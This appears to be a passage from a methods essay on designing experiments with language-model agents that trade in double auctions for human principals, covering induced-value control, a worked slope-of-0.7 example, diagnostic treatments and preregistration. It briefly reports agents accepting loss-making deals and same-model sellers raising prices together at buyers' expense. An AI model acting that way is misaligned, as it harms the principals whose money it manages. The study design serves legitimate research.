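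A rising price clock would need fewer copies. The agent sees the price rise and decides at each step whether to stay or exit. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found in *Engineering Simplicity* that four older models played closer to the best strategy with a clock than with sealed bids. Gemma 3 27B bid on average $5.30 below value in the sealed auction and $0.30 below value with the clock.

But clocks can fail when a model skips the steps. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5-mini output the best strategy outright and never completed the step-by-step procedure, which left no clock bids to analyze. Separate yes-or-no offers are safer, but the experimenter should still pilot them.

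### A slope of 0.7

Suppose one model produces these averages:

| Redemption value | Mean highest accepted price | Principal's profit at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | −4 |
| 60 | 58 | 2 |
| 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 100 | 86 | 14 |

Each increase of 20 in the value raises the highest accepted price by 14, so the slope is 14/20 = 0.7. The intercept is 44 − 0.7 × 40 = 16, which gives

highest accepted price = 16 + 0.7 × value.

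The slope would be 1 and the intercept 0 if the assigned value fully controlled the agents' decisions, and the slope would be 0 if the value had no effect. Control here is partial, which costs principals money at both low and high values. Buyers with a value of 40 accept prices up to 44, so some of them buy at a loss. Buyers with a value of 100 refuse an offer of 95 that would have earned their principals 5 points. The line shows buyers overpaying at values below about 53 and being too cautious at values above that.

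Market efficiency might not reflect any of this. At a price of 55, the buyers with values of 60, 80 and 100 would still buy and those with a value of 40 would refuse, so the market could capture all 300 points.

A similar test with people came close to full control. Parkhurst, Shogren and Dickinson (2004), in *Negative Values in Vickrey Auctions*, assigned students values between −$5 and $8.90 and let them make losses. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid one's value. The estimated slope of bids on values was 0.98 and the intercept was 13 cents, statistically compatible with 1 and 0. But in the sessions that mixed positive and negative values, the slope was 1.14 for positive values and 0.83 for negative ones. The experimenter should therefore check the bids at each value separately, because errors can cancel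 out in the overall slope.

Some models do very well on tasks simpler than a full market. In Shah and colleagues' second-price auctions, GPT-5-mini's bids differed from the assigned value by 0.2 percent on average, compared with 8.7 percent for GPT-4o and 55 percent for the small model Llama 3 8B. A current model might therefore score well above 0.7, but it would still need testing in a double auction, where it has to deal with a history of offers and many other traders.

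### What could cause partial control

The same line can be written as

0.7 × value + 0.3 × 53.3.

Agents may be weighting their own value by 0.7 and some reference price near 53 by 0.3. They could take the reference price from the market's early offers, which Agrawal and colleagues found could influence the rest of a session. To test this, the experimenter has a program make the opening bid and ask, and sets both 20 points higher in half the sessions. If the reference price comes entirely from those offers, every highest accepted price should rise by about 0.3 × 20 = 6 points.

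But an average can have this form even if no individual agent behaves this way. If 70 percent of buyers accept prices up to their value and 30 percent accept anything up to 53, the averages are practically the same as if every buyer behaved this way. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart without another treatment by plotting the individual results. The difference matters to a principal, who in the mixed case would have a 30 percent chance of getting an agent that ignores the value.

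A habit of bidding below value, carried over from other auctions, could also lower the slope. Bidding this way makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o bid 82 to 88 percent of its value on average under first-, second- and third-price rules, although the best strategy differs among them. This habit can't be the whole explanation here, because 85 percent of 40 is 34, not 44. To test for it, the experimenter can add a sentence telling the agent that the final price is fixed and that holding out can't improve it. If the habit is lowering the slope, buyers with high values should then start accepting higher prices.

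Eagerness to complete a trade could explain the losses at the low end. An agent trained to finish tasks may treat ending the round without a unit as a failure. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible. In its bargaining games, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept losing deals in 8.9 percent of negotiations when it knew only its own value or cost. To test this explanation, the experimenter can add a sentence to the instructions saying that not trading is a normal result. If eagerness is the cause, the highest accepted price should then fall mainly for buyers with a value of 40.

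Agents may also make mistakes in the market that they didn't make in the profit test, where they had nothing else to keep track of. To test this, the program in another treatment prints the principal's profit or loss next to each final offer. If the slope rises to 1, the agents were probably failing to do the calculation in the market.

Economists have mistaken such errors in people for preferences. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott tried to measure how much subjects valued a card they could exchange for $2. The measured values differed from $2 and had features that other researchers often cite as evidence of unusual preferences. Cason and Plott traced the gap to subjects who misunderstood the task. A slope of 0.7 could likewise look like a preference for moderate prices when the agents have misread the offer.

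The experimenter makes each change in separate sessions because a habit of bidding low and an eagerness to trade could together produce the line in the table. If she changed both sentences at once, she couldn't tell their effects apart.

### Other treatments

**Reversed objective.** In these sessions, the agent's instructions are to earn its principal as little as possible. A buyer with a value of 60 should refuse a price of 45 and accept a price of 75. If it still refuses 75, a habit of buying cheaply is probably interfering. Many agents will probably pass. In *Can Large Language Models Trade*, Lopez Lira reports that models trading in a simulated stock market followed their instructions even when this lost money, and didn't pursue profit unless told to. Passing would show only that the agent can pursue either goal.

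Agents normally know only their own value or cost, but in the public-payoff sessions they know everyone's. Erdogan and colleagues' results suggest that this could matter a great deal. They ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price. When agents knew the exact values and costs rather than only their ranking, the share of possible gains captured fell from 94.6 to 64.1 percent in Claude Opus 5.5's markets and from 97.4 to 62.1 percent in Grok 4.7's, but only from 93.6 to 92.0 percent in Claude Sonnet 5's. Sellers demanded more and most buyers offered less, so many pairs didn't trade even though both sides could have gained.

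The effect may be smaller in a market like Smith's, where agents can revise their offers. In experiments on people, *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that full information about values and costs did not by itself stop prices from converging. The experimenter should compare the slope and the market's total gains, because agents could bargain harder during the round and still judge a final offer correctly.

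Some sessions use copies of one model, and others mix three models. The experimenter compares each model's slope in the two settings to see whether the slope changes when the model trades with copies of itself. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* gives a reason to make this comparison.

That 2026 study found that when every trader used the same language-model strategy, sellers kept raising their asking prices and gained at the buyers' expense. The price ended at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, above the predicted 15. The study compared these traders with simpler programs but not with a mixture of models, so it can't show that using one model caused the high price.

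Agrawal and colleagues did mix models. The average price was 91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and 89.37 with both, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Any price from 80 to 100 clears their market, because five buyers valued a lot at 100 and five sellers valued it at 80. A price above 90, which they treated as the competitive price, therefore isn't evidence of collusion by itself. The present design has a narrower range of market-clearing prices, 50 to 60, which makes unusual prices easier to recognize.

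**Binding budget.** Each buyer's budget equals its redemption value, and the program rejects any higher payment. This shows how much the market's results depend on a rule against losses. If every buyer with a value of 40 would have paid exactly 44, capping their payments at 40 raises the best-fitting slope from 0.70 to 0.76. The agents' judgment hasn't improved, so the experimenter shouldn't count this as better control. A company might still want the rule to prevent losses.

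**Real gains for a human principal.** In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and the employees exchanged goods based on the deals from only one. The experiment varied which model represented people, but it didn't test whether agents behave differently when they know that a person's money is at stake.

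To test this, the experimenter recruits a human principal for every agent. In half of the sessions, she tells the agent that its principal will receive a fixed payment. In the other half, she tells it that the payment will depend on the agent's profit in one randomly chosen round. Both statements are true. Both prompts mention a real person and real money, so a difference in slope would suggest that the link between profit and payment matters. Each principal starts with enough money to cover any loss.

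### Fixing the plan and reporting the result

Before the first session, the experimenter posts the exact model versions, ten wordings of the instructions, the number of sessions and the rules for excluding data. She plans 20 baseline sessions per model, two with each wording, and the same number for each treatment.

She calculates one slope per session, because the 32 highest accepted prices within a session aren't independent. Suppose the 20 slopes average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√20 = 0.034, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.77, well below 1.

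She also needs to decide in advance what would count as full control. She might require the 95 percent interval for the mean highest accepted price to lie within 3 points of the value, for each of the four values. Finding no significant difference from a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 isn't enough, because a noisy experiment could easily produce that result.

Finally, she holds back some payoff tables until she has analyzed the rest. One of them adds 100 to every value and cost. For a buyer with a value of 140, the fitted line predicts a highest accepted price of 16 + 0.7 × 140 = 114. If the agents' reference price moves up with the market, the prediction is 144. The new sessions can show whether the line holds outside the original numbers and, if it doesn't, whether a moving reference price explains why.

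She would report that this model, when told to maximize its principal's earnings, raised its highest accepted price by 0.70 points for each extra point of value, and that it sometimes bought at a loss when the value was 40. She would also give the results for each treatment and wording. She would attribute a preference for moderate prices to the model only if the other explanations had failed their tests.

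The table sets out how this design replaces each of Smith's conditions.

| Laboratory condition | What fails with models | Substitute | What the substitute cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsatiation | The model has no use for money or points | An assigned objective, checked with a reversed one | Whether the model wants anything |
| Saliency | The model never receives the reward | Profit calculations on new cases, and real payments to a principal that depend on the agent's profit | Whether the model values the payment or only responds to the description |
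| Dominance | Habits from training compete with the payoffs, and larger stated payoffs may not outweigh them | The slope and intercept, with a separate treatment for each likely cause | How strong the same habits will be in a different task |
| Privacy | Copies may act alike even when they know only their own payoffs | Private against public payoffs, and copies against mixed models | Whether different models share habits because of similar training |
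| Parallelism | A deployed agent has other instructions, tools and trading partners | Payoff tables held back until the end, and human principals with real gains | How the agent will perform in a particular real market |
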